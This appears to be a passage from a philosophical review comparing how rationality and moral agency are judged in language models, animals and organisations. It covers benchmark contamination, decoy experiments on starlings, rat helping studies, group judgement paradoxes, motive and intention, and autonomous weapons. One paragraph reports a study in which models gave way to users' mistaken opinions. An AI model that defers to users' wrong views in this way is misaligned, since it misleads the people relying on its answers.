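This bias differs from omission bias because no moral theory supports giving opposite advice about the same act when only the wording of the question has changed. Dentella and colleagues extend their argument to biases found only in models, including this one. A model whose advice doesn't depend on which way round the woman asks the question is better in at least that respect, though they are right that developers who correct the bias must still decide which answer the model should give.

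Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views do not hold up, because the way the options were presented had distorted them. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same dilemmas, options and rating scales that people had received. If labels affect a model more than they affect people, identical materials may not make the comparison fair, so the researchers ran supplementary checks for the effects of order and labels.

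Models can also be too ready to agree with users. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, added a user's wrong opinion to probability problems. When the opinion came with a mistaken argument written by another model, accuracy fell by 34% on average, and every model was affected. People give in to bad arguments too, but the study did not test people, so it is unclear whether models are worse. The classic bias problems don't include anyone's opinion, so they would not reveal this weakness in people or models.

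### Flattering scores

A human test can also make a model look better than it is. Psychologists usually assume that the person taking a test hasn't memorised the answers, but the best-known problems and their solutions appear many times in the text that models learn from. The problem is older than language models. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that developers who know what kinds of task an intelligence test contains can work out a general solution and write it into a program, as happened with ANALOGY in the 1960s. It recommends testing how well a system acquires new skills instead.

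Avena and colleagues tried to separate memory from reasoning. They gave eight models, each with and without written reasoning, 50 exercises from a university textbook and 20 problems designed to mislead intuition. The average score was 0.96 on the textbook exercises and 0.59 on the misleading problems. The models did almost perfectly on famous puzzles in their original form, but their performance fell by over 20% on average on versions disguised with new stories.

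One disguised version of the Monty Hall problem changes the right answer from swapping to staying. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers a swap. Swapping wins two times out of three. In the new version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable "golden" sheep, which the contestant wants. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if there are two. The contestant sees that it is the ordinary sheep.

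Over 600 such games, the contestant can be expected to start with each of the three prizes 200 times. When the golden sheep is behind the chosen door, the host has to reveal the ordinary one in all 200 games. When the car is behind it, the host can reveal either sheep, and reveals the ordinary one in about 100. When the ordinary sheep is behind it, the host has to reveal the golden one. The contestant therefore sees the ordinary sheep in about 300 games, and already has the golden one in 200 of them. The contestant should refuse the swap, but several models gave the famous answer, which is to accept it.

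Avena and colleagues' results support the claim that a perfect score on famous puzzles overstates how well a model will do on unfamiliar ones. They don't support the paper's broader conclusion that current models are "not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners". Half of the tested configurations had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and these did markedly worse on the misleading problems. The best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 0.84. The study had no human participants, and someone who had read about Monty Hall might well recommend the swap too. Trained mathematicians have got the original problem wrong, and nobody concluded that they could not reason about probability.

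Zhou and colleagues also checked whether models had memorised the answers, and found little sign of it. They changed names and numbers in three of their tests, and most models scored about the same as before. GPT-4o got 0.882 both times, and DeepSeek-V2.5 fell only from 0.647 to 0.588. But the edits were slight. In one puzzle, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is when it covered half. They changed 48 to 24, so the answer went from 47 to 23, but a model that had memorised the trick of subtracting one would still get it right.

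### Tests made for machines

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating a model's score on a human test as evidence of a human trait. They compare this to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm and concluding from a reading of zero that the robot is dead.

Their argument depends on how psychologists build a test. To measure extraversion, for example, psychologists write questions that they expect extraverts to answer differently, give them to a large sample of people, and keep the questions whose answers vary together as the theory predicts. A simple model of an answer is

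Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ × ξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the answer to question i, ξ is the person's real level of extraversion, λᵢ is how strongly the answer reflects that level, αᵢ is a baseline for the question and εᵢ is random noise. Psychologists estimate αᵢ and λᵢ from human answers. Comparing two groups makes sense only if the test has measurement invariance, meaning that test-takers with the same ξ have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody can assume this for people and language models, and that studies of personality questionnaires have found that models' answers don't vary together the way people's do.

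Without this check, a human-looking score may mean nothing. Suppose a model rates itself 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 for both "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet". The second statement is scored in reverse, so its 4 becomes a 2, and the average is 3. Human averages on one such test lie between 2.89 and 3.66. A model that gives the same answer to every question can therefore score like an ordinary person.

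Sühr and colleagues would rather researchers looked for traits that distinguish models from one another, which may have no human equivalent. They admit that basic questions remain open, such as whether a model is more like an individual or a population, and what a representative sample of models would be. Researchers have an advantage in testing models because they can reorder the options and repeat a question without the model remembering its first attempt. They can also train several models on the same material before comparing them. Sühr and colleagues accept that existing tests are useful for ranking models trained on the same data, as long as nobody treats the ranking as a measure of intelligence.

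Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi defend giving human tests to language models by arguing that the models exist to produce human-like language. This defence is weak for a model that a hospital uses to estimate risks, because nobody wants human-like mistakes there. Their definition of rationality provides a better defence, since it counts an agent, human or artificial, as rational if it reasons according to the rules of logic and probability, and those rules don't mention people. Every nurse who owns a cat is a nurse, so the probability that John is a nurse who owns a cat can't be higher than the probability that he is a nurse. A model that assigns the first a higher probability has made a mistake, even though psychologists first used such questions on students.

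Sühr and colleagues could accept all of this, because they object to inferring a trait from a score. The lily-pad puzzle comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to measure whether people stop to check an answer that feels right, in this case 24 days. A model that answers 47 is correct by a standard that applies to anyone, but it may never have been tempted by 24, so its answer is poor evidence that it is reflective. The test can therefore be a fair measure of a model's accuracy but not of its character. The same distinction applies to scores for consistent choice, since whether a set of preferences contains a cycle does not depend on who holds them.

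A correct answer also supports fewer predictions about a model than about a person. Examiners can test would-be lawyers on a small part of the law because a candidate who knows that part usually has the other abilities that legal work requires. Models can pass bar exams too, but Sühr and colleagues mention that a judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases an AI system had invented. A bar exam doesn't need to check whether candidates invent cases, because people who know enough law to pass rarely do. A law firm that wants a model to draft court filings has to check for this separately.

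## The same criteria applied to animals and organisations

Researchers applied human criteria to animals and organisations long before they applied them to language models, and met some of the same difficulties. Scotto (2024), in *The Anthropocentric Bias in Animal Cognition*, finds anthropocentric bias in the study of animals. When an animal turns out to have an ability that people thought uniquely human, some theorists look for another ability that only humans have, instead of asking which other species share the first. If theorists change a criterion whenever an animal meets it, they are using it to exclude animals.

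### Three meanings of "rational"

Some of the disagreement about whether animals are rational is verbal. The Oxford zoologist Alex Kacelnik pointed out in *Meanings of Rationality* (2006) that different disciplines define "rational" differently. Philosophers and many psychologists call a belief or an act rational if the agent reached it by sound reasoning. Economists call choices rational if they are consistent, however the agent arrived at them. Biologists can call behaviour rational if it maximises inclusive fitness, an animal's success in passing on its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. They judge the behaviour over the range of conditions in which the species evolved, so one unlucky outcome doesn't make it irrational.

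An animal can meet one of these standards and fail another. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, a commentary on work by Kacelnik and two colleagues, relays their example of animals that occasionally try a poorer source of food to check whether it has improved. Their choices can look intransitive, but the habit is useful where food supplies change. Consistent choices can also be biologically disastrous. The biologist Niko Tinbergen described oystercatchers that tried to sit on a giant model egg instead of their own. Always preferring the larger of two eggs is perfectly consistent, but a bird that acts on this preference may hatch nothing. A couple who decide after careful thought to have no children also do badly by the biological standard, but we wouldn't say they had made a mistake. Fitness may explain an animal's behaviour, but it is not something an agent ought to aim at.

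Sound reasoning is the hardest of the three to establish. In 2002 Betty, a New Caledonian crow in Kacelnik's laboratory, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. She seemed to have worked out what shape she needed, but she may have been relying partly on a natural habit. In 2016 other researchers reported that wild-caught crows of the same species bend twigs in a similar way when they make tools.

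### Hungry birds

Consistency should be easier to test, because it concerns only behaviour. People often fail the test that the language models failed when choosing investments, in which someone adds an inferior option, or decoy, to the original two. A customer who hesitates between a small, cheap coffee and a large, expensive one may choose the large one after the café adds a medium coffee at the same price as the large. By 2004 researchers had reported similar effects in honeybees, hummingbirds and grey jays.

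Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, suspected that the experiments themselves had caused these effects. Researchers can describe the options to people, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them. If the options are foods, the decoy changes how much the animal has eaten by the time it chooses.

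They trained starlings to peck coloured keys, each of which delivered a set amount of food after a set wait.

| Option | Food | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 units | 10 seconds |
| Quick | 2 units | 4 seconds |
| Slow decoy | 5 units | 20 seconds |
| Small decoy | 1 unit | 4 seconds |

The large and quick options gave the same amount of food per second of waiting. The slow decoy was worse than the large option, and the small decoy was worse than the quick one. But a 60-second pause followed every delivery, so the slow decoy gave 5 units every 80 seconds and the small decoy gave 1 unit every 64 seconds. Birds that trained with the slow decoy were therefore better fed.

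In one experiment, ten starlings chose between the large and quick options with no decoy, while the researchers gave them extra food to match what one decoy or the other would have supplied. The birds preferred the large option more strongly when they had received less food. Twelve other starlings then trained with real decoys. The researchers let food intake vary with the decoy for six of them, and these birds again preferred the large option more strongly when they were less well fed, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). For the other six, the researchers equalised intake with extra food and found no difference in preference between the decoys.

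Two further findings count against the idea that the decoys had distorted the birds' comparisons. First, once a bird had trained with a decoy, its preference did not differ significantly whether or not that decoy was on offer. Second, psychological theories of the decoy effect predict that the small decoy will make the quick option more attractive, because the quick option beats it outright, but the underfed birds that trained with the small decoy shifted towards the large option instead.

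The experiment used only six birds, so it could have missed a weak effect. But it shows that hunger alone can produce what looks like inconsistency. Schuck-Paim and colleagues give the example of a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee right after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Nobody would call the diner irrational, because consistency only requires someone to have the same preferences when they are in the same state.

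Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the grey jays. One group of jays had repeatedly chosen between one raisin and three, and had collected about 62 raisins each. Another group could take only one at a time, and had collected about 25 each. Both groups then chose between one raisin near the mouth of a tube and three raisins deeper inside, where a jay presumably feels less safe. The jays that had collected fewer raisins chose the three more often, as one would expect of birds with more to gain.

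Hunger doesn't explain every seemingly irrational choice, and Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that it does. In *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, Pompilio and Kacelnik describe starlings that had received identical food from two sources, but had been hungrier when they fed from one of them. The birds preferred the source they associated with greater hunger, whatever their state when they chose, so a difference in present hunger can't explain the preference.

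Starlings will even give up food for information that they can't use. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, one option delivered food half the time, without indicating beforehand whether it would come. Another delivered food less often, but immediately signalled whether it was coming. The birds preferred the second option, although the signal couldn't help them get more food. When they could choose between the signals directly, they chose the one for certain food over those for a 50% chance more than 80% of the time, so they weren't confused about the odds. The researchers suggest that starlings value such information because it is useful in the wild, where a bird that knows its prey has escaped can stop chasing it.

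### Moral motives without responsibility

An animal can choose consistently without ever acting for a good reason. On the standard account of moral agency, acting for moral reasons and being responsible go together, so a creature that can't reflect on its motives is capable of neither. The philosopher Mark Rowlands separates the two in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), where he calls a creature a moral subject if moral considerations sometimes motivate it, and a moral agent only if it is also responsible for what it does.

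Suppose a child's crying upsets a dog, and the dog goes over to comfort the child. The child's distress is a good reason to help, and it may motivate the dog even if the dog has no concept of a reason. If the dog reliably responds to suffering like this, Rowlands would count it as a moral subject, though we wouldn't blame it if it didn't help.

Followers of Kant object that a creature that can't examine its motives is merely pushed by them. Someone who feels an urge to hit a colleague can ask whether to act on it, and this seems to give them a control that the dog lacks. Rowlands replies that reflection can't create control where there was none, and he calls the hope that it can "the miracle of the meta". If a person has no control over their urges, they may have no more control over which thoughts about those urges they find convincing, and thinking about those thoughts only raises the same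 problem again.

The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks reflection is enough for control. But if reflection doesn't give people more control than dogs have, we need another explanation of why people are responsible and dogs are not. Perhaps it is that people understand much more about what they are doing and how it affects others. Responsibility would then come in degrees, as it seems to in growing children.

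### What the rats wanted

Rowlands argues that animals could have moral motives. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular animal does, and the best-known one is reported in *Helping a cagemate in need* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason, 2011). The researchers put a rat in an arena with a tube whose door could be opened only from the outside, for one session a day over 12 days. For 30 of the rats, the tube held a trapped cagemate. For 40 others, it held a toy rat or nothing, and some of these rats had a cagemate on the far side of a screen. Of the 30 rats with a trapped cagemate, 23 learned to open the door consistently, compared with 5 of the 40 others.

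Some rats also had a second tube, containing five chocolate chips. They opened both tubes equally quickly, and the freed rats ate an average of 1.5 of the chips. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues concluded that rats free their companions to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat", and admitted that nobody can prove an animal's inner motive. The difference matters to Rowlands because a rat that only wants to end its own discomfort is not moved by its companion's suffering in the way a moral subject would be. It would be just as satisfied if it could leave the room.

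A rat might also open the door because it wants company. To test this, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues had nine rats release their cagemates into a separate arena, and the rats kept opening the door for weeks. But all nine had learned to open it when doing so brought them company. Alan Silberberg and co-authors reported in 2014 that rats that started with the separate arrangement never learned to release their companions. Rats that had already learned to operate the door kept doing so even when this freed nobody. Freed rats also often went back into the tube, so it may not have been very unpleasant once they were used to it.

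An earlier team had taken rats' release of another rat from a pool of water as a sign of empathy. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues found that the rescuers were drawn by the other rat's company and by being near the water. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* reports that rats that had freed a companion from a box many times kept opening the box when it was empty, perhaps because they had simply learned the task.

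The newest evidence favours helping. Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, used a divider that kept the two rats apart after the release. Five of eight rats became regular openers for a trapped cagemate, and four of eight did so for a stranger of an unfamiliar strain, while none of the eight rats given an empty tube learned to open it. In a larger group, 31 of 56 rats freed their companions. In another experiment, without the divider, the researchers suppressed a brain region involved in reward while rats were learning the task. These rats spent less time in friendly contact with the rat they had freed, but five of the eight still became openers.

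This is strong evidence that rats don't open the door only for company afterwards, but weaker evidence of concern, because a rat could still be trying to relieve its own distress. Experiments with drugs have the same problem. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues, 2016) reports that rats on an anti-anxiety drug freed their companions less often but readily opened the tube for chocolate. So a rat apparently has to be somewhat upset before it helps, which fits either explanation. The rats whose stress hormones rose most on seeing a trapped companion helped least. That is a little surprising if they were only seeking relief, though very stressed rats may be too frightened to act. Psychologists who study helping in people often give participants an easy way to leave, since someone who only wants relief can take it instead of helping.

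Nowbahari, Scohier and colleagues (2009), in *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, Use Precisely Directed Rescue Behavior to Free Entrapped Relatives*, found that ants use carefully directed movements to free trapped nestmates, but not ants from elsewhere. The researchers didn't attribute this to shared feelings. According to the University of Oxford's *Rat and ant rescues 'don't show empathy'*, a team that included Kacelnik compared this study with one on rats and argued that such experiments can't distinguish helpful behaviour from genuine empathy. The rescues alone don't justify crediting rats and not ants with empathy, though there may be other good reasons to do so, such as the similarity between rat brains and ours.

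Sceptics can also ask too much of animals. Many follow Morgan's Canon, a nineteenth-century rule against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one will do. Scotto objects that researchers apply the rule only to animals. Someone who helps a friend move house may also look forward to having dinner with them, but we don't usually conclude that the kindness was fake. Similarly, showing that rats like company doesn't show that they lack concern.

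### Groups with inconsistent views

An organisation, unlike a rat, can state its reasons, but those reasons may be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss this problem in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose a charity's three trustees must decide whether to build a clinic in a village. They agree that they should build it only if the village needs a clinic and the charity can afford one, and they vote on each condition.

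| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Trustee 2 | yes | no | no |
| Trustee 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each trustee is consistent, but if the charity adopts the majority view on every question, it contradicts itself. It holds that the village needs a clinic, that the charity can afford one, and that these two claims are not both true.

The problem isn't rare. A trustee can consistently accept both claims, only p, only q, or neither. If these four positions are equally likely and the three trustees decide independently, 6 of the 64 possible combinations produce the inconsistency, or about 9%. In a very large group with the same odds, the figure approaches 25%. A majority accepts p half the time and q half the time, so it accepts both in about a quarter of cases. In those cases the majority still rejects "p and q", because only about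 a quarter of the members accept it.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements on connected claims like these if it must meet three conditions. The rule must work for any consistent views the members may have, treat all members equally, and decide every claim in the same way, using only the votes on that claim.

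The trustees could vote only on p and q and accept whatever follows. They would then build the clinic, although two of the three think they shouldn't. Or they could vote only on whether to build it. They would then refuse, but the charity could not give the village a reason, because most trustees reject each of the possible ones. They could also take trial votes, notice the conflict and discuss which result to change. Whatever they do, the procedure has to keep track of how the group's judgements fit together. List and Pettit infer that a group can be an agent in its own right, since its view on a question may differ from most members' view.

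Talking about "the charity's view" is useful even if, as a sceptic could reply, the phrase is only shorthand for a rule that three people follow. A supplier who wants to know whether the charity will order bricks needs to know what decision its procedure will produce, and could be misled by asking each trustee privately whether building is a good idea. On Dennett's view of belief, this usefulness is a reason to credit the charity with beliefs.

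List extended the argument to machines in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). For List, an agent represents how things are, has goals, and uses its representations to pursue those goals by acting on its surroundings. A well-run company can do this, and so can some AI systems. Someone who accepts that companies are agents therefore can't deny that an AI system is one just because it isn't human.

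List goes further and tentatively argues that both companies and AI systems could be morally responsible if, roughly, they face morally significant choices, can understand and assess those choices, and have enough control to act on that assessment. List recommends that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or someone else has taken on the liability.

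### What carries over to machines

Earlier text in a conversation can change a language model's later choices, much as earlier meals changed the starlings'. A model that buys stock for a shop may rightly stop preferring apples to pears after it has ordered 200 apples. But researchers can restart a model from exactly the same state, which they can't do with a starling. If the model then makes conflicting choices, a change of state can't justify them.

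Evolutionary explanations apply less well to language models. When rats and people behave alike, shared ancestry gives us some reason to suspect similar causes, and researchers can look for them in brain regions and hormones that both species have. A language model doesn't share that ancestry. If it writes that it can't bear to see anyone trapped, the wording most likely comes from similar statements by people in the text it learned from. This doesn't prove that the model has no concern for anyone, but it makes the resemblance much weaker evidence of concern than it would be in another mammal. The starlings' preference for useless information also made sense in the conditions in which they evolved. The nearest equivalent for a model is its training, in which developers decide what to reward.

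List and Pettit's result applies unchanged to machines, because the proof doesn't depend on the voters being people. Suppose a bank asks three models whether an applicant's income is high enough, whether the documents are genuine, and whether both are true, and takes the majority answer to each question. It may then refuse a loan to someone who passed both checks. If the bank has to give applicants a reason, it should have the models vote only on the two checks and derive the decision from the results.

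The comparison with companies is less helpful for deciding whether a machine could be responsible. Semler (2025) points out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a company isn't conscious but its members are, so someone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness can say that the members supply it. Companies are evidence that an agent needn't be a single conscious mind, but not that it can do without conscious minds. The members also make it possible to hold a company to account. A fine can change how a bank treats applicants because the people who run it stand to lose money or their jobs. The three models have no money or jobs to lose, so any penalty for their decisions has to fall on the bank or the developer.

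## Whether motive and belief decide if an act is right

Suppose the bank's three models refuse someone a loan because of a foreign-sounding surname, and the applicant could never have repaid it anyway. A careful loan officer would also have refused, so the bank can defend the result, but many people would still object to how the models reached it. Philosophers have long argued, at first about human decisions, over whether a bad reason can make an otherwise good decision wrong.

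### Credit for doing the right thing

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even a child, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant says that the shopkeeper does what duty requires, but that his honesty has no moral worth because he isn't motivated by duty. A supermarket till also charges everyone the same price without being motivated by duty.

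Kant writes in the preface to the *Groundwork* that the command not to lie holds for all rational beings, not only for humans, and he refuses to base morality on human nature. If he is right, nobody can object that applying the command to machines holds them to a rule made for people. A critic would have to argue that he was wrong about what reason requires, or that a particular machine isn't rational in the relevant sense.

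One part of Kant's theory does depend on what people are like. People have inclinations that conflict with duty, so they experience the moral law as a command. Kant thought that a perfectly good will, such as God's, would follow the same law without needing to be commanded. In one of his best-known examples of moral worth, a man whose grief has left him without sympathy for anyone still helps others because it is his duty. Kant doesn't make this human weakness a requirement, so never being tempted to do wrong would not by itself prevent a program from earning moral credit. The till can't earn it because it has no idea of duty to act on.

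Many philosophers think Kant's requirement is too strict even for people. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes he is wronging Jim's owner. Huck doesn't act from duty as he understands it, but Arpaly still gives him credit because he responds to Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping him right. She also thinks credit comes in degrees. Someone who would help even if it required great sacrifice shows more concern for what matters morally than someone who helps only when it is easy.

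Julia Markovits proposed in 2010 that an act has moral worth if the agent does it for the same reasons that make it right. On her view, what the agent would have done in other circumstances doesn't matter. One of her examples is a dog lover who risks his life to rescue strangers, but would have abandoned them if his dog had needed rescuing at the same time. Markovits thinks he deserves full credit for the rescue.

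Defenders of Kant's view can object that Huck was lucky, because a boy with the same feelings might also help a friend escape a deserved punishment. That is true, but people who act from duty need luck too, since some are badly mistaken about what their duty is.

Arpaly's and Markovits's views are easier for a machine to satisfy than Kant's. A model that withdrew a recommendation because the treatment would hurt the patient might meet their conditions without any concept of duty, provided the patient's pain really moved it. Arpaly's theory doesn't establish whether anything can move a model in this sense. As Semler points out, Arpaly is concerned with how much credit agents deserve for particular acts, not with which entities can deserve credit at all.

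### Whether intention can make an act wrong

An act can be permissible without earning any credit, as the shopkeeper's is. Whether a bad intention can make an act impermissible is more controversial. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot whose country is at war with a villainous enemy. His superiors have ordered him to bomb a town that has an arms factory and a children's hospital, and he asks whether he may do it. Thomson thinks it would be absurd to tell him that it depends on whether he would be aiming to destroy the factory or to kill the children. The pilot needs to know about the war, the factory and the hospital, which he can't learn about by examining his own motives.

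Scanlon agrees, and explains why intention seems to matter. We use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticise how other people decided. A pilot who wants to kill children has decided badly, even if bombing the factory was permissible.

The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas, implies that Thomson and Scanlon are wrong. It holds that we may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a large enough good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or as a means. Warren Quinn defended a version of it in 1989. A pilot who kills children to demoralise the enemy is using them for his own purposes, while one who bombs the factory gains nothing from their presence. Defenders can also reply to Thomson that the pilot doesn't have to look inward to discover his intention, because he is choosing between two plans, and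 it makes sense to advise him to adopt one and reject the other.

The doctrine has an awkward consequence, though. Suppose that destroying the factory would save thousands of lives, but the only available pilot hates the children. If his hatred makes the raid wrong, he should stay on the ground unless he can change his intention, and thousands of people will die because of his state of mind. Thomson and Scanlon avoid this result, but they have more difficulty with acts that seem to be defined partly by their aims, like Lillehammer's case of someone who reveals an embarrassing truth to humiliate. In a milder example from Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum, bringing Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous, while bringing them only to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful. But spite can be permissible, so this example doesn't refute Thomson.

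Suppose two targeting programs select the same factory for the same night and predict the same casualties. One program's scoring rule subtracts points for civilian deaths, while the other's adds points for them because its designers want to terrify the town. On Thomson's view, a commander deciding only about that night's raid can ignore the difference. A defender of double effect can't ignore it, but can check it more easily than a human pilot's intention because the scoring rule is written down. The intention that matters may well be the designers', so we can apply the doctrine without first deciding whether the program intends anything.

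### What the doctor can know

Belief more plausibly affects what someone ought to do than motive does. In 1991 Frank Jackson described a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not completely cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

Suppose a complete cure is worth 100, partial relief 80 and death −1,000.

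| Drug | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

Jill should clearly prescribe A, even though she knows that one of B and C would do better. If the right act is always the one with the best actual result, Jill is certain to act wrongly by prescribing A. G. E. Moore accepted this kind of conclusion in 1912, and added that people who act on the best available forecast don't deserve blame when it turns out wrong. Jackson thought that a moral theory should be able to guide a doctor who has to choose now, but Moore's standard gives Jill no usable advice.

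Whether Jill's choice is right depends more on her evidence than on her beliefs. With these values, prescribing B is better than prescribing A only if the probability that B is the cure is above about 98.2%. If Jill were 99% confident because of a hunch, she would calculate B's expected value as 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89 and favour B. But the hunch would be a poor justification for prescribing it if the patient died.

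A hospital program might have good grounds for the same confidence, such as the patient's genetic record and data from thousands of earlier cases. It should then recommend B, although Jill should prescribe A if she has to decide alone. If she knows that the program is right 99% of the time in such cases, she has good reason to switch to B. If it is right only 90% of the time, the expected value of following it is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, and she should stay with A.

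We can assess a program's recommendation by asking what information it had and how strongly that information supported the recommendation, without deciding whether the program believes anything in the full sense. But we can't judge by results alone, because we would condemn careful doctors whose patients were unlucky and approve of reckless ones who guessed right.

### Soldiers who kill for the wrong reasons

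The best-known argument that a machine's lack of motives matters is about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Most objections to these weapons concern faults that better engineering might remove. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) look for objections that would still apply to a far better weapon.

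One argument is that moral judgement can't be reduced to a list of rules, while a computer can only follow rules. It relies on the work of philosophers such as John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that any moral code, however subtle, will sometimes give answers that seem wrong if people apply it mechanically. John Danaher replied in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) that programmers needn't write the rules, since a machine could learn its own from a large set of examples. Language models now answer moral questions in roughly this way, so the lack of a complete written moral code no longer settles whether machines can answer them well.

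Purves and colleagues also distinguish factual, practical and moral mistakes. A soldier may take a farmer for a fighter, fire too late after a sound decision, or misjudge what the facts morally justify. They accept that machines might make fewer factual and practical mistakes than people. Danaher supposes that a soldier with good moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would make 200 such mistakes and the machine 50. It is hard to see how the soldier's better reasons could make up for 150 more wrongful attacks.

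Purves and colleagues' other argument tries to explain why reasons still matter. The just war tradition requires a state to go to war with the right intention, and they think everyone who decides matters of life and death has a similar duty to act for the right reasons. They support this with two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who has always wanted to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When a country populated mainly by that group invades his own, he joins the army and eagerly kills enemy soldiers. The other is a sociopath who gets no pleasure from hurting people but never treats the harm an act would cause as a reason against doing it. He joins the army too, perhaps because he loves following orders, and is very effective. Both men attack only legitimate targets and never use excessive force.

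Purves and colleagues expect readers to find it troubling to send either man to war. They argue that an autonomous weapon, like the sociopath, can't act for moral reasons, because a weapon can't act for reasons at all. On some theories, acting for a reason requires a belief and a desire. On others, the agent must regard some consideration as counting in favour of the act, or the consideration must seem important to the agent. Purves and colleagues think that machines have none of these attitudes. In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, Simpson (2024) considers the argument unsound but points out that it is meant to apply even if weapons could make moral decisions as well as people do.

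They think there is a strong reason against using such weapons, but that other reasons can outweigh it, for example if the weapons make significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. So they could accept Danaher's machine, but they would add that we had given something up by using it, and that a conscientious soldier who made the same number of mistakes would have been better.

The example of the racist soldier supports this argument less than it seems to. Readers are told that he will never attack a civilian, but this is hard to believe of a man who wants to murder people because of their ethnicity. Some of the discomfort probably comes from imagining what he would do when nobody was watching. Unlike a weapon, he also hates the people he kills.

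The sociopath is a better comparison. Purves and colleagues admit that some sociopaths get into real armies, but see a difference between failing to keep a few out and deliberately recruiting large numbers. They also admit that soldiers who don't feel moral conflict would be spared some psychological harm. We expect a human being to care about killing, so the sociopath's indifference seems like a defect. A rifle can't care about killing, and nobody objects to issuing rifles on that ground. The soldier who fires the rifle supplies the reasons. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether an autonomous weapon is more like the soldier or the rifle.

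Purves and colleagues say that their objection can be restated, using Markovits's account, as the claim that autonomous weapons can't perform acts with moral worth. But Kant's shopkeeper, who charges a fair price out of self-interest, also does nothing of moral worth, and that is no reason to avoid his shop. The objection therefore needs a further argument to show that killing is different.

### Where the reasons might come from

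*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, contends that the argument rests on an incoherent idea, because it treats the weapon as enough of a decision-maker for its reasons to matter while denying that it can have reasons. If the weapon decides nothing, we should examine the reasons of the people who built and launched it, and if it does decide, we need to know why it can't base its decisions on reasons.

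The objection Purves and colleagues raise has an awkward consequence for landmines. They consider a mine with sensors that can tell a soldier from a child. They concede that their objection applies to this mine but not to an ordinary one, which explodes under anyone, because only the new mine would "choose whom to kill". They also think that sparing children would be a moral improvement, which we should weigh against the objection. But it is strange to object to the sensors at all, since a child who survives stepping on the new mine has no complaint about its motives, and the old mine would also have killed any soldier the new one kills.

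Dombrovszki (2021) argues in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* that commanders can supply the right intention. The traditional rule applied to leaders who take a country to war, and the military chain of command places much of the responsibility on the people who give orders. Armies also want weapons that follow instructions without emotion, so the resemblance to the sociopath is deliberate. This last point explains the weapons' design but does not justify it, since an army might want a sociopath for the same reason.

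Dombrovszki also accuses critics of a double standard, because most philosophers welcome driverless cars, which sometimes have to make life-and-death decisions. Purves and colleagues had already argued that cars exist for peaceful purposes and make such decisions rarely, while weapons make them all the time. Dombrovszki answers that soldiers are legitimate targets in a just war, so only accidental killings of civilians should count in the comparison. This misses the point of the sociopath example, because the sociopath killed only legitimate targets. In any case, Purves and colleagues don't insist on exempting cars. They say any machine should meet a high standard before people let it make such decisions, and that perhaps none could.

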